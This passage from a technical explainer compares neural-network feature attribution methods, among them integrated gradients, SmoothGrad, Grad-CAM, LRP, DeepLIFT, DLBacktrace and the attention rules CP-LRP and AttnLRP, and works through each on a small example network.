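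- The mean of the data may be a state that never occurs. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns of this for models of physical systems such as weather.
- A blurred copy of the input keeps its broad colours, so the scores favour edges and fine texture.
- Random noise has no fixed blind spot, but some of its pixels will match the input by chance.

Averaging over many references removes the dependence on any one of them. Expected gradients does this with real inputs from the training data, drawing a new reference x′ and a new position α for each gradient:

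aᵢ = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α·(x − x′)) ]

For the example network, suppose the references (0, 0) and (0, 1) are equally likely. They give scores of (6, −3) and (4, 0), which average to (5, −1.5). The average scores sum to 3.5, which is the output of 3 minus the average reference output of −0.5. Sampling adds noise, so expected gradients needs more points than integrated gradients to reach the same completeness gap.

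*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) measured how much the reference matters, using 500 ImageNet photographs and the network ResNet18. The table gives DiffID, a faithfulness score where higher is better.

| Method | Black | Mean colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
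| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Replacing a black reference image with a blurred copy of the input nearly doubled the score of ordinary integrated gradients, but this doesn't show that blur is the best reference in general. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, a blurred reference did especially well in tests that removed pixels by blurring them, so a reference can score higher because it matches the way the test removes pixels.

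*Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) observes that no rigorous theory identifies an optimal reference, and proposes weighting several references by how well they suit the input. *FRInGe* (2026) defines the reference through the model's predictions instead of choosing an input by hand. A user with a specific question may do better to build the reference from that question. For example, a forecaster who wants to know why today's forecast differs from the seasonal norm can use the average for that date as the reference, and the scores will explain the difference.

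### Better paths

The other two methods in the table change the path. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, 2021) uses the gradients to choose a path that changes the least important pixels first. The straight line changes all pixels together and picks up noise from regions that have little to do with the prediction. Guided integrated gradients keeps completeness, but Sarpong and Commey point out that it no longer guarantees equal scores for symmetric inputs. The spectral version goes from coarse structure to fine detail, and its scores vary least with the reference. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) keeps the straight line but samples references along it, which amounts to weighting some parts of the line more than others.

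### SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM

SmoothGrad addresses noise in plain gradients. It adds random noise ε to the input n times and averages the gradients:

aᵢ = (1/n) · Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x + εₖ)

At the example network's unstable point, x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, small symmetric noise turns h1 on in half the copies. SmoothGrad therefore averages the two gradients for x1, 3 and −1, to about 1, and the score changes gradually as the input moves. Sarpong and Commey show that with Gaussian noise this average estimates the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model. This result does not hold for the common variant that averages absolute values. SmoothGrad requires n backward passes and does not satisfy completeness. It also does not reliably fix saturation. At x = 2 in the earlier example, small noise never moves x below 1, where the output still changes.

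Grad-CAM works on the feature maps of a convolutional network, the grids of activations that record where in the picture each learned pattern occurs. It averages the gradient of the class score over each map, uses the averages as weights, and adds up the weighted maps:

L = ReLU( Σₖ wₖ · Aᵏ ),  where wₖ is the average of ∂f/∂Aᵏ over all positions

The result is a coarse heatmap, which is then enlarged to the size of the photograph. Grad-CAM usually uses the last convolutional layer, so it can't be applied directly to a network without one. Researchers have adapted it to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches, but a table of loan data has no comparable grid. Grad-CAM's scores also describe regions of an internal layer and do not add up to the change in the output.

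### From words to embeddings

Tokens are discrete, with no small step from "cat" to "dog", so a token has no gradient. Gradient methods therefore work on the token's embedding, which may contain thousands of numbers. Gradient times input multiplies each number by its gradient and sums the products to get one signed score per token. Another option is to score each token by the size of its embedding's gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to the embedding but doesn't show whether the token raised or lowered the output.

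Sundararajan and colleagues defend their all-zero reference for text by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that zero and padding embeddings are unfamiliar inputs to a model that predicts the next token, which was not trained to treat them as missing information. The paper's own language model is trained to fill in masked tokens, so the mask embedding is a natural reference. The points between the reference and the input are also a problem, because a blend of two embeddings usually doesn't correspond to any word. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes discretized integrated gradients, which follows a nonlinear path to better reflect the discreteness of text.

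### Accuracy on transformers

These difficulties show up in tests on transformers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses sentences in which a model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. The verb's subject determines the right form, so a good attribution should rank the subject highly. The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

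| Model | Size of the gradient | Gradient times input | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.775 | 0.292 | 0.080 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.592 | 0.262 | 0.277 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.283 | 0.365 | 0.241 |

Gradient times input was no better than chance on GPT-2 small and only somewhat better on Llama. Arras and colleagues left out integrated gradients because tuning its reference input requires known answers, which nobody has in ordinary use.

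Liu and colleagues included integrated gradients, with 20 points per path, in a comparison on six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They replaced the highest-scoring tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, gradient times input did clearly better in six, while integrated gradients, despite its extra passes, did clearly better in only one. The two methods were within 0.01 of each other in the other five. Both far outperformed random scores. The apparent conflict with the verb test arises because the two tests measure different things. Removing a token can upset a prediction even if the token isn't the grammatical evidence for it.

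Their own methods, Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope, also take one backward pass but use more than a single token's logit. Fisher Scope measures how strongly each input token affects the direction in the final hidden state that most changes the whole predicted distribution. Temperature Scope does the same for the model's confidence. The better of the two significantly beat the best older method in ten of the twelve combinations, even though neither uses the correct token. Integrated gradients did better in *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to steer models and found the method more reliable than plain gradients or SmoothGrad on both language and vision-language models.

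*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) traces part of the problem with gradient-based scores to multiplication and division inside transformers. For f = x1·x2 at x1 = 2 and x2 = 3, the output is 6, but gradient times input gives each factor a score of 6, for a total of 12. For f = x1/x2, the two scores sum to 0. Attention multiplies values by weights that depend on the input, and layer normalisation divides by a standard deviation, so both distort the scores. LibraGrad changes only the backward pass, where it treats the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants.

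Mehri and colleagues tested this on a vision transformer by removing the highest-scoring parts of images from four datasets. Random scores got 26.9 on their measure, where higher is better. Integrated gradients averaged 36.6 and gradient times input 37.0. LibraGrad raised gradient times input only to 38.1, and made it worse on X-ray images. It raised FullGrad+, which also adds up scores from the intermediate layers and the biases, much more, from 48.1 to 62.8. Integrated gradients handles the product correctly, giving 3 to each factor, but it scored no better than gradient times input, so a correct total is not enough for an accurate ranking.

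The correction also makes the method somewhat less portable, because someone has to identify each operation that needs a new backward rule. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) instead reweights the ordinary gradients, which are available from any differentiable model, and leaves a combination with LibraGrad to future work.

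## Tracing the output back layer by layer

Backward-tracing methods start from the output's value instead of its gradient, divide it among the units that produced it, and keep dividing until they reach the inputs. Bach and colleagues introduced the oldest, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), in 2015. According to *Layer Wise Relevance Propagation*, a page from the German research institute Fraunhofer HHI, the institute's group developed LRP with TU Berlin and the University of Oslo for convolutional networks and support vector machines, an older type of classifier. Researchers later extended it to recurrent networks and clustering.

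### The backward procedure

LRP takes one forward pass and one backward pass:

1. Run the input through the network and store every activation.
2. Pick the output to explain, usually a logit, and set its relevance to its value. All other outputs get 0.
3. Split each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions to the unit's sum.
4. Add up the shares that each lower unit receives, then repeat step 3 one layer further down until the relevance reaches the input.

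Write xⱼ for the activation that enters a layer at position j, wⱼₖ for the weight from there to unit k, bₖ for the unit's bias and Rₖ for its relevance. The basic rule for step 3 is

Rⱼ = Σₖ (xⱼ·wⱼₖ / zₖ) · Rₖ,  where zₖ = Σⱼ xⱼ·wⱼₖ + bₖ

In the example network, with x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, the output of 3 consists of 6 from h1 and −3 from h2, so those are the relevances of the hidden units. The sum inside h1 is 3, with 4 from x1 and −1 from x2, so the 6 splits into 8 for x1 and −2 for x2. The sum inside h2 is also 3, with 2 from x1 and 1 from x2, so the −3 splits into −2 for x1 and −1 for x2. The relevance of x1 is therefore 8 − 2 = 6, and the relevance of x2 is −2 − 1 = −3.

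The *Developer Documentation* for Julia-XAI, a family of explanation packages in the Julia programming language, breaks the rule into four operations. The software computes each zₖ, divides each Rₖ by its zₖ, sends the quotients back through the weights, and multiplies the results by the stored activations. In the example's hidden layer, the quotients are 6/3 = 2 and −3/3 = −1. Sending them back through the weights gives 3 for x1 and −3 for x2, and multiplying by the inputs gives 6 and −3.

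Software for computing gradients can already send numbers back through a layer's weights, so a package can use it to apply the rule to any linear layer, such as a fully connected or convolutional one, without writing out the full weight matrix. Attention layers need additional rules because they multiply activations by one another.

### How much relevance to start with

Packages start with different amounts at the output. Julia-XAI starts with 1 instead of the output's value, which turns the example's scores of 6 and −3 into 2 and −1. *LRP*, the method's documentation page in the PyTorch library Captum, describes scores that sum to 1 after division by the output. The package that Sankarapu and colleagues released for DLBacktrace starts with 100 by default.

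This rescaling makes effects look enormous when the output is close to zero. At x1 = 1.01 and x2 = 1, the example network returns 0.03, and the basic rule gives 3.03 and −3. Rescaling the output to 1 turns these into 101 and −100.

Dividing by a negative output is more misleading because it reverses every sign. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 3, the output is −4 and the scores are −1 and −3. Captum's scaling turns them into 0.25 and 0.75, as though both inputs had raised the output. Captum's advice is to multiply its scores by the output before comparing them with those of other methods. This also restores the signs.

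### Why the basic rule equals gradient times input

The numbers sent back to the inputs in the worked example, 3 and −3, are the network's gradients, because on a ReLU network the basic rule is another way of calculating gradient times input. This can be shown one layer at a time.

Suppose a unit's relevance equals its activation times the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. This is true at the output, where the gradient is 1. If a unit's ReLU is on, its activation equals zₖ, so dividing Rₖ by zₖ leaves the gradient. By the chain rule, multiplying these gradients by the weights and adding them up gives the gradients one layer down. Multiplying those by the activations xⱼ gives the lower layer's relevances, so they also equal activation times gradient. A unit whose ReLU is off passes down neither relevance nor gradient.

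In LXT, a PyTorch library for applying LRP to transformers, the function for a close variant of the basic rule consists of just a division, one gradient call and a multiplication by the input. According to its documentation, this method works only if the module performs a linear operation.

The basic rule also has the same weaknesses as gradient times input. In the earlier saturation example, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the hidden unit is off at x = 2. The whole output of 1 comes from the constant, so x again scores 0.

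### What biases do to conservation

A bias contributes to a unit's sum, so the basic rule assigns it a share of the unit's relevance. That share never reaches an input, so conservation holds only if the relevance assigned to biases is counted along with the relevance assigned to inputs.

Suppose h1 in the example network has a bias of −1, so that h1 = ReLU(2·x1 − x2 − 1). For the same input, h1 is now 2 and the output is 4 − 3 = 1. The relevance of h1 is 4, which splits into 8 for x1, −2 for x2 and −2 for the bias. With the shares from h2 added, x1 and x2 again score 6 and −3, which total 3, or three times the output.

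Completeness also fails here. The modified network returns 0 when both inputs are zero, so complete scores would have to sum to 1. Sarpong and Commey say that LRP satisfies "conservation by construction, hence completeness". This small network is a counterexample unless the bias keeps its own score and the output is compared with zero.

LRP can also leave biases out of the denominator. All of h1's relevance then goes to the inputs, as 5.33 and −1.33, and the final scores are 3.33 and −2.33. These sum to the output of 1 but no longer equal gradient times input. Sarpong and Commey say that biases break the equivalence between the two methods, which is true for this version of LRP. If the denominator includes the biases, as in Julia-XAI's formula, the scores equal gradient times input but the input scores no longer sum to the output.

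### Other rules for splitting relevance

LRP's basic rule offers little advantage over gradient times input. The main reason to prefer LRP is its other rules, which change how each unit splits its relevance.

The epsilon rule adds a small constant ε to the magnitude of the denominator, which prevents division by a number near zero. It also shrinks the relevance passing through each unit, most of all where positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. With ε = 1, each unit in the example passes on three quarters of its relevance, so two layers leave 1.69 of the original 3. An ε of 1 is far larger than normal. LXT's example uses one millionth, which would make hardly any difference here. Captum can report the missing amount as a "convergence delta", so a nonzero delta does not necessarily mean that the calculation went wrong.

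The gamma rule favours positive contributions by replacing each weight w with

w + γ·max(0, w)

With γ = 1, positive weights double and negative ones stay the same. The output unit's contributions become 12 and −3, so its relevance of 3 splits into 4 for h1 and −1 for h2. Inside h1, the contributions become 8 and −1, so the 4 splits into 4.57 and −0.57. Inside h2, both weights double, so the −1 splits in the same proportions as before, into −0.67 and −0.33. The final scores are 3.90 and −0.90.

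The positive-only rule ignores negative contributions altogether:

Rⱼ = Σₖ [ max(0, xⱼ·wⱼₖ) / Σⱼ max(0, xⱼ·wⱼₖ) ] · Rₖ

All of the output's relevance goes to h1, and all of that goes to x1, so the scores are 3 and 0. If no activation is negative, the gamma rule approaches this result as γ grows.

Julia-XAI's *API Reference* treats the positive-only rule as one case of the alpha-beta rule, which splits relevance among positive and negative contributions separately. The alpha-beta rule multiplies the positive shares by α and the negative shares by β, then subtracts the negative part from the positive part. α − β must equal 1 so that a unit with relevance R passes on αR − βR = R. The positive-only rule has α = 1 and β = 0, while the package's defaults are α = 2 and β = 1.

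| Rule | Relevance of h1 and h2 | Scores for x1 and x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 and −3 | 6 and −3 | 3 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 4.5 and −2.25 | 3.38 and −1.69 | 1.69 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 4 and −1 | 3.90 and −0.90 | 3 |
| Positive-only | 3 and 0 | 3 and 0 | 3 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 6 and −3 | 8 and −8 | 0 |

The last total is 0 because h2 receives no negative contributions. The β term is therefore zero, and h2 passes on α times its relevance, which is −6 instead of −3. The condition α − β = 1 preserves the total only in units that receive contributions of both signs.

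*Relative Attributing Propagation* (2019) describes a related problem in photographs. When positive and negative relevance are propagated separately, both concentrate on the same parts of the object. Combining them with α = 2 and β = 1 cancels much of each and leaves positive and negative pixels scattered right next to one another, which makes the heatmap hard to read as evidence for or against a region.

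Favouring positive contributions gives cleaner pictures, but it can give credit to an input that has no effect. Consider the network

y = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(x2)

in which x2 always cancels out. At x1 = x2 = 1, the output is 1, and the basic rule correctly gives x2 a score of 0. The gamma rule with γ = 1 gives it 0.33, and the positive-only rule gives it 0.5, the same as x1. Sarpong and Commey note that LRP can give relevance to irrelevant features under certain rules, and this is how it happens.

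Most users apply different rules to different layers. According to Julia-XAI, for example, the alpha-beta rule is common in the lower layers. Sarpong and Commey, citing Montavon and colleagues, report that such mixtures reflect a model's behaviour more accurately than any single rule. Captum chooses a default rule for each type of layer unless the user specifies another. If a paper gives its method only as "LRP", readers therefore lack most of what they need to reproduce its heatmaps.

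### DeepLIFT and its explicit reference

DeepLIFT also works backward through the layers, but it passes back differences between two runs of the network, one on the input and one on a reference input that the user chooses. It records how much each unit's activation differs between the runs. Sarpong and Commey describe two ways of handling nonlinear functions. The Rescale rule is simpler, while RevealCancel treats positive and negative influences separately when they oppose each other.

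Under the Rescale rule, each nonlinear function gets a multiplier, which is the change in its output divided by the change in its input:

m = (h − h′) / (z − z′)

Here z and h are the values before and after the function, and primes mark the reference run. Linear layers keep their weights as multipliers. Each route from input i to the output has a product of multipliers, and the score of input i is the sum of these products times xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

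This solves the saturation problem. In the network y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), moving from the reference x = 0 to x = 2 changes the ReLU's input from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the ReLU's multiplier is −1/−2 = ½. The two minus signs in the network cancel, so x also has a multiplier of ½. Its score is ½·2 = 1, which is the full change in the output. The gradient at x = 2 is 0, but the multiplier includes the change that occurred before the function became flat.

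Biases don't cause a problem either, because they are the same in both runs and cancel out of the differences. In the example network with a bias of −1 on h1 and a reference of zeros, the ReLU's input rises from −1 to 2 while its output rises from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is ⅔. The scores are 3.33 and −2.33, which sum to 1, as completeness requires. LRP gives the same scores if its denominator omits the biases, because both hidden units are 0 at the reference.

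In the original example network, DeepLIFT gives x1 a score of 6 and x2 a score of −3 when the reference is all zeros. If the reference is instead x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, the input of h1 rises from −1 to 3 and its output rises from 0 to 3, so the multiplier is ¾. The scores are then 4 for x1 and 0 for x2, as in the earlier comparison of references.

*DeltaTrace* (2026) applies the same idea to reasoning language models and proves that the total stays the same on any computation graph without loops. The proof requires that, at every operation, the change in the output equals the sum of the changes in the inputs, each multiplied by a suitable slope. Replacing an operation's contribution with those of its inputs then leaves the total unchanged. If several later operations use the same value, their slopes add up. When a function's input is the same in both runs, the ratio of differences becomes 0/0,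 so *DeltaTrace* uses the derivative instead.

Conservation of this kind does not make the division among inputs unique. DeepLIFT uses only each unit's values in the two runs, whereas integrated gradients also depends on the path between them, which is why they disagree on the network G from the first section, G = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)). Along the straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), the outer ReLU is off for the first half, so integrated gradients counts no effect there and gives 1.5 for x1 and −0.5 for x2. The outer ReLU's input and output both rise by 1 overall, so DeepLIFT gives it a multiplier of 1 and returns 2 and −1. Sarpong and Commey cite a result by Ancona and colleagues that the two methods agree for small input changes in networks of linear layers and simple monotone functions, but warn that the result does not automatically extend to transformers.

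### DLBacktrace: the graph and the default mode

DLBacktrace follows the same general procedure as LRP. As Sankarapu and colleagues describe it, the software first builds a graph of the model with the output nodes as the root and the input nodes as the leaves. It then passes relevance through the graph breadth-first, handling all nodes at one distance from the root before going further. It stops once every input node has its relevance.

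In the example network, this order is y, then h1 and h2, then x1 and x2. Arya-xAI, the product documentation from the company that developed the method, explains that breadth-first order avoids processing a node twice. In a network with skip connections, which carry a value past several layers, an order based only on distance from the output can be wrong. The node where a skip connection begins is close to the output by the short route, but its relevance cannot be divided correctly until the share from the long route has arrived too. Software that works on individual operations, such as autoLRP, can follow the order that automatic differentiation uses, which guarantees that every share arrives before a node's relevance is divided.

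In default mode, each unit carries a single relevance r. Write Xp for the sum of the positive contributions wᵢxᵢ to the unit, Xn for the sum of the negative ones, and b for the bias. The unit's relevance splits into three parts:

T = Xp + |Xn| + |b|

Rp = (Xp / T)·r,  Rn = (Xn / T)·r,  Rb = (b / T)·r

The first two parts then go to the unit's inputs:

rᵢ = (wᵢxᵢ / Xp)·Rp  if wᵢxᵢ is positive

rᵢ = −(wᵢxᵢ / Xn)·Rn  if wᵢxᵢ is negative

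rᵢ = 0  if wᵢxᵢ is zero

If an input feeds several units, its relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from them. No input receives Rb, and Sankarapu and colleagues attribute any loss of relevance to biases.

The formulas look more complicated than they are. Since Rn is negative whenever r is positive, the minus sign in the second case makes the result positive. Both cases then reduce to one expression:

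rᵢ = (|wᵢxᵢ| / T)·r

The default mode therefore splits relevance by the absolute size of each contribution. In the example network, h1 contributes 6 to the output and h2 contributes −3, so the output's relevance of 3 splits into 2 for h1 and 1 for h2. Inside h1, the contributions of 4 from x1 and −1 from x2 split the 2 into 1.6 and 0.4. Inside h2, the contributions of 2 from x1 and 1 from x2 split the 1 into 0.67 and 0.33. The final scores, 2.27 for x1 and 0.73 for x2, sum to 3.

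The absolute values in T are essential. If T were the plain sum Xp + Xn + b, as it is in the contrastive mode below, h1 would get 6 and h2 would get 3, because the minus sign would still turn the negative share positive. The inputs would then score 10 and 3, a total of 13 for an output of 3. Readers can use the example network to catch this mistake in a reimplementation and to check the released package, whose code may differ from the published equations. Code that follows the equations will return about 75.6 and 24.4 with the default starting relevance of 100.

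Scores can still be misleading when their total is right. In the example network, raising x2 lowers the output, but x2 gets a positive score. In the network where x2 always cancels out, the three contributions are 1, 1 and −1, and each gets a third of the relevance. Two of them come from x2, so x2 scores 0.67 and x1 scores 0.33, even though x2 has no effect on the output.

A default-mode score thus measures how much signal passes through an input or unit. This makes it suitable for pruning the parts of a network that contribute little, which is one of the uses Arya-xAI gives for it. It is a poor guide to which inputs supported a decision, and Arya-xAI recommends the contrastive mode for that purpose.

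### Saturated units

DLBacktrace also adjusts for saturated units, whose activation function is near its upper or lower limit. The adjustment applies only to monotone functions, which never change direction. Positive contributions get no relevance when the function is saturated at its lower end, because they did not raise the unit's activation, and negative contributions get none when it is saturated at its upper end.

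A sigmoid is a function that rises from 0 to 1. If a sigmoid unit has contributions of 10 and −2, its input is 8 and its activation is above 0.999. If its relevance is 3, the default formulas give 2.5 to the positive contribution and 0.5 to the negative one. The saturation condition then sets the 0.5 to zero.

The equations printed by Sankarapu and colleagues do not redistribute the 0.5, so the unit passes on only 2.5 of its 3. The unit has no bias, so this conflicts with their statement that biases cause all losses. An implementation could avoid this by leaving blocked contributions out of T. The equations also do not specify how close to its limit a function must be to count as saturated, so a slight change in the input could push a unit over the threshold and make the scores jump.

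### Contrastive mode

The contrastive mode gives every unit two relevances, a positive one for support and a negative one for opposition. Sankarapu and colleagues recommend it for finding features that count against a prediction. At each unit, Algorithm 1 calculates the signed sum T = Xp + Xn + b, then sets a "relevance polarity" of 1 or −1 by comparing T with zero and the two relevances with each other. Algorithm 2 uses the polarity to determine which contributions receive which relevance.

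The four cases in the two algorithms follow one rule. The larger relevance goes to the contributions with the same sign as T, and the smaller goes to those with the opposite sign. Within each group, the relevance is split in proportion to the size of the contributions, and it never moves between the supporting and opposing streams. For example, if T is positive and the unit mostly supports the output, its positive contributions get the supporting relevance because they made T positive. If the unit mostly opposes the output, the same contributions get the opposing relevance.

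The algorithms do not specify how much supporting and opposing relevance the output starts with. For the example network, 6 and 3 are natural amounts because the output is 6 − 3. The output's sum is positive and its supporting relevance is larger, so h1 gets 6 of support and h2 gets 3 of opposition. Algorithm 2 also requires reading Xn as a magnitude, because a negative Xn would make the opposing relevance negative and distort later comparisons.

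| | Support | Opposition |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 6 | 0 |
| h2 | 0 | 3 |
| x1 | 6 | 2 |
| x2 | 0 | 1 |

All the support in h1 goes to x1. The sum in h2 is positive and its opposing relevance is larger, so its positive contributions, 2 from x1 and 1 from x2, share the opposition. Subtracting opposition from support gives 4 for x1 and −1 for x2, which sum to 3. This describes the network better than the default mode does, because x2 now counts against the output.

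It still doesn't record that input x2 also lowers h1, because h1 has no opposing relevance to pass on. The result also depends heavily on the starting amounts. If the output starts with a support of 3 and no opposition, the opposing stream stays empty at every layer, and the scores are 3 and 0, the same as under LRP's positive-only rule.

A stream can also have no recipients. If both relevances of a unit are above zero but all its contributions have the same sign, the smaller relevance is lost. Biases affect the sign of T but receive no relevance, which agrees with Arya-xAI's statement that the contrastive mode ignores them when it calculates relevance.

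The two streams are best read together. In the example, x1 has both the most support and the most opposition, the pattern *Relative Attributing Propagation* found in photographs. From a map of opposing relevance alone, x1 would appear to be the main reason against the output, when on balance it is the main reason for the output.

### The reference hidden in the rules

Sankarapu and colleagues' claim that DLBacktrace needs no baseline is partly right. The user does not have to choose a reference input or sample other data, and the same input always gets the same scores. But DLBacktrace still uses a fixed reference of zero, as does the basic rule of LRP.

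LRP's zero baseline comes from the first-order Taylor expansion used to derive its rules. The expansion describes how a function changes between a chosen point, called the root point, and the actual input. Each input's term is its difference from the root point times the function's slope for that input. For h1, the slopes are 2 and −1. With a root point of (0, 0), the terms are (2 − 0)·2 = 4 and (1 − 0)·(−1) = −1, which are the contributions that the basic rule uses. Sarpong and Commey accordingly state that LRP is equivalent to gradient times input when the input is measured from a zero baseline.

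Other rules correspond to other root points. The gamma rule with γ = 1 has its root point for h1 at about (0.29, 0.57), where the sum inside the unit is zero. For the positive-only rule, the root point is (0.5, 1). There x2 has its actual input value, so its distance is 0 and it receives no relevance from h1. The root point can differ for each unit and each input, so these rules have no single reference that a publication could print beside the heatmap.

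Moving the zero shows that it matters. Suppose a developer measures x2 from 1 instead of 0, using u = x2 − 1, and adjusts the biases to match:

h1 = ReLU(2·x1 − u − 1)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + u + 1)

y = 2·h1 − h2

The network makes the same predictions as before. The input that was x1 = 2 and x2 = 1 is now x1 = 2 and u = 0, and the output is still 3. u contributes nothing to either sum, so its score is 0 under every rule described here. The basic rule gives 6 to x1 and leaves −3 with the biases. DLBacktrace's default mode gives 2.27 to x1 and loses the other 0.73 at the biases.

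Developers routinely move the zero in this way, because many models of tabular data take standardised inputs, in which 0 stands for the average. If such a credit model evaluates an applicant with an average income, these methods give income no relevance, however much the model relies on it. With integrated gradients or DeepLIFT, the user can choose a different reference and see how the scores change. With LRP and DLBacktrace, the scaling of the inputs determines the reference, so anyone who publishes scores from these two methods should report the scaling.

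## Tracing through attention and through any computation graph

LRP's basic rule and DLBacktrace's default mode both assume that a unit multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, also multiply activations by other activations. Tracing relevance through these steps requires extra rules, and researchers disagree about which to use.

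### What attention computes

Attention lets each token draw on information from other tokens. For every token, the layer uses trained weights to calculate three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query of token j with the key of each token i, which gives a score Zⱼᵢ. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output for token j is the weighted average of the values. If the tables Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and d is the length of a key, then

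Z = QKᵀ / √d

A = softmax(Z), where Aⱼᵢ = exp(Zⱼᵢ) / Σₘ exp(Zⱼₘ)

O = AV

Suppose a token attends to two others with scores of 1.10 and 0. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the values are the single numbers 4 and 8, the output is 0.75·4 + 0.25·8 = 5.

### Why the basic rule fails

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) names three operations in transformers that the standard LRP rules do not fit: products of activations, softmax and layer normalisation.

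In the product AV, neither A nor the values V are fixed weights. Treating one factor as the weights sends all the relevance to the other. Doing this for both at once doubles the total, as gradient times input did for x1·x2.

Softmax is not a sum of the scores' contributions. If every score is 0, each of n tokens still gets a weight of 1/n, so part of the result doesn't come from the scores, much as a bias doesn't come from the inputs. Raising one score also lowers every other token's weight.

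Layer normalisation has the same problem as the quotient x1/x2. Multiplying all of a token's activations by 10 leaves the result practically unchanged, so the gradient-times-input scores sum to 0 and the relevance vanishes.

Early attempts to apply LRP to transformers used the standard rules. According to Achtibat and colleagues, these rules became numerically unstable at the softmax and did not conserve relevance in matrix products.

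### CP-LRP, AttnLRP and DLBacktrace's attention rule

Ali and colleagues introduced the simplest remedy, CP-LRP, in 2022. It treats the attention weights as constants, so the values receive all the relevance and the queries and keys receive none:

R(Vᵢₚ) = Σⱼ (Aⱼᵢ·Vᵢₚ / Oⱼₚ) · R(Oⱼₚ)

The index p runs over the entries of a value. In the small example, an output relevance of 5 splits into 3 for the first token's value and 2 for the second's. CP-LRP also treats the standard deviation in layer normalisation as a constant. Arras and colleagues point out that the early code applied LRP rules only inside attention blocks, not in the feed-forward layers between them, so "CP-LRP" results in two papers may come from different procedures.

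Achtibat and colleagues credit CP-LRP with a considerable improvement but argue that blocking the relevance does not solve the problem of nonlinear operations. Their own method, AttnLRP, gives half of the relevance to each factor of a product:

R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ [ Aⱼᵢ·Vᵢₚ / (2·Oⱼₚ) ] · R(Oⱼₚ)

R(Vᵢₚ) = Σⱼ [ Aⱼᵢ·Vᵢₚ / (2·Oⱼₚ) ] · R(Oⱼₚ)

An equal split is also what Shapley values give for a product of two factors, if a missing factor counts as 0. The half that goes to the attention weights then passes through the softmax by a rule that comes from a first-order Taylor expansion:

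R(Zⱼᵢ) = Zⱼᵢ · [ R(Aⱼᵢ) − Aⱼᵢ · Σₘ R(Aⱼₘ) ]

Finally, each score's relevance splits in half again, between the query and the key. These formulas omit a small constant that prevents division by zero.

In the example, the values receive relevance of 1.5 and 1, and so do the attention weights. The softmax rule turns the weights' relevance into −0.41 for the first score and 0 for the second. The first score's relevance is negative because favouring the first token, which has the smaller value, lowered the output to 5 from the 6 that equal attention would have given. CP-LRP cannot show this because it assigns no relevance to the scores.

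The total is less satisfactory, since 2.5 went into the softmax and only −0.41 came out. The remaining 2.91 belongs to the constant term of the Taylor expansion, so relevance is conserved only if that term counts as a recipient. The split between the scores is also somewhat arbitrary. Adding 1 to both scores leaves the attention weights unchanged but changes the relevance of the scores to −0.79 and 0.38. A developer could cause such a shift by adding the same vector to every key, without changing any prediction. Like the rules for linear layers, the softmax rule therefore uses zero as an implicit reference point.

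Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) find in *Revisiting LRP* that existing LRP methods also violate conservation by assigning no relevance to the positional encoding, which transformers need to represent the order of the tokens.

DLBacktrace handles attention differently. Algorithm 3 by Sankarapu and colleagues multiplies the incoming relevance by both factors and never divides by the output:

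r_QK = (r_O · x_V) · x_QK

r_V = (x_QK · r_O) · x_V

r_Q = (r_QK · x_Q) · x_K

r_K = (x_K · r_QK) · x_Q

r_Attn = r_Q + r_K + r_V

Here r_O is the relevance that arrives at the attention output, and each x is the activation named in its subscript. If a product of 2 and 3 has a relevance of 6, AttnLRP gives each factor 3, while these equations, which lack the denominator, give each factor 6·2·3 = 36.

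| Treatment | Relevance of the two values | Relevance of the two scores | Total from an output relevance of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 3 and 2 | 0 and 0 | 5 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 and 1 | −0.41 and 0 | 2.09 |
| DLBacktrace, Algorithm 3 | 15 and 10 | 15 and 10 | 50 |

The last row uses the attention weights as x_QK. Sankarapu and colleagues instead define x_QK as the output of QKᵀ, the scores before softmax, and give no rule for the softmax itself. Taken literally, their definition gives the second token no relevance because its score is 0, even though that token contributed 2 to the output of 5.

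The example has no biases, so they cannot explain the tenfold gain in the table. Within a single output number, the inflation multiplies every share by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. The ranking changes across several outputs, because large outputs inflate their shares more than small ones and negative outputs reverse the signs. Transformers also have a skip connection around each attention layer, and the inflated relevance on the attention route would far outweigh the relevance on the skip route. The released package may normalise its scores in a step missing from the equations. Anyone planning to use it on a transformer can check by running one attention layer with known numbers and adding up the resulting scores.

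### A product of three factors

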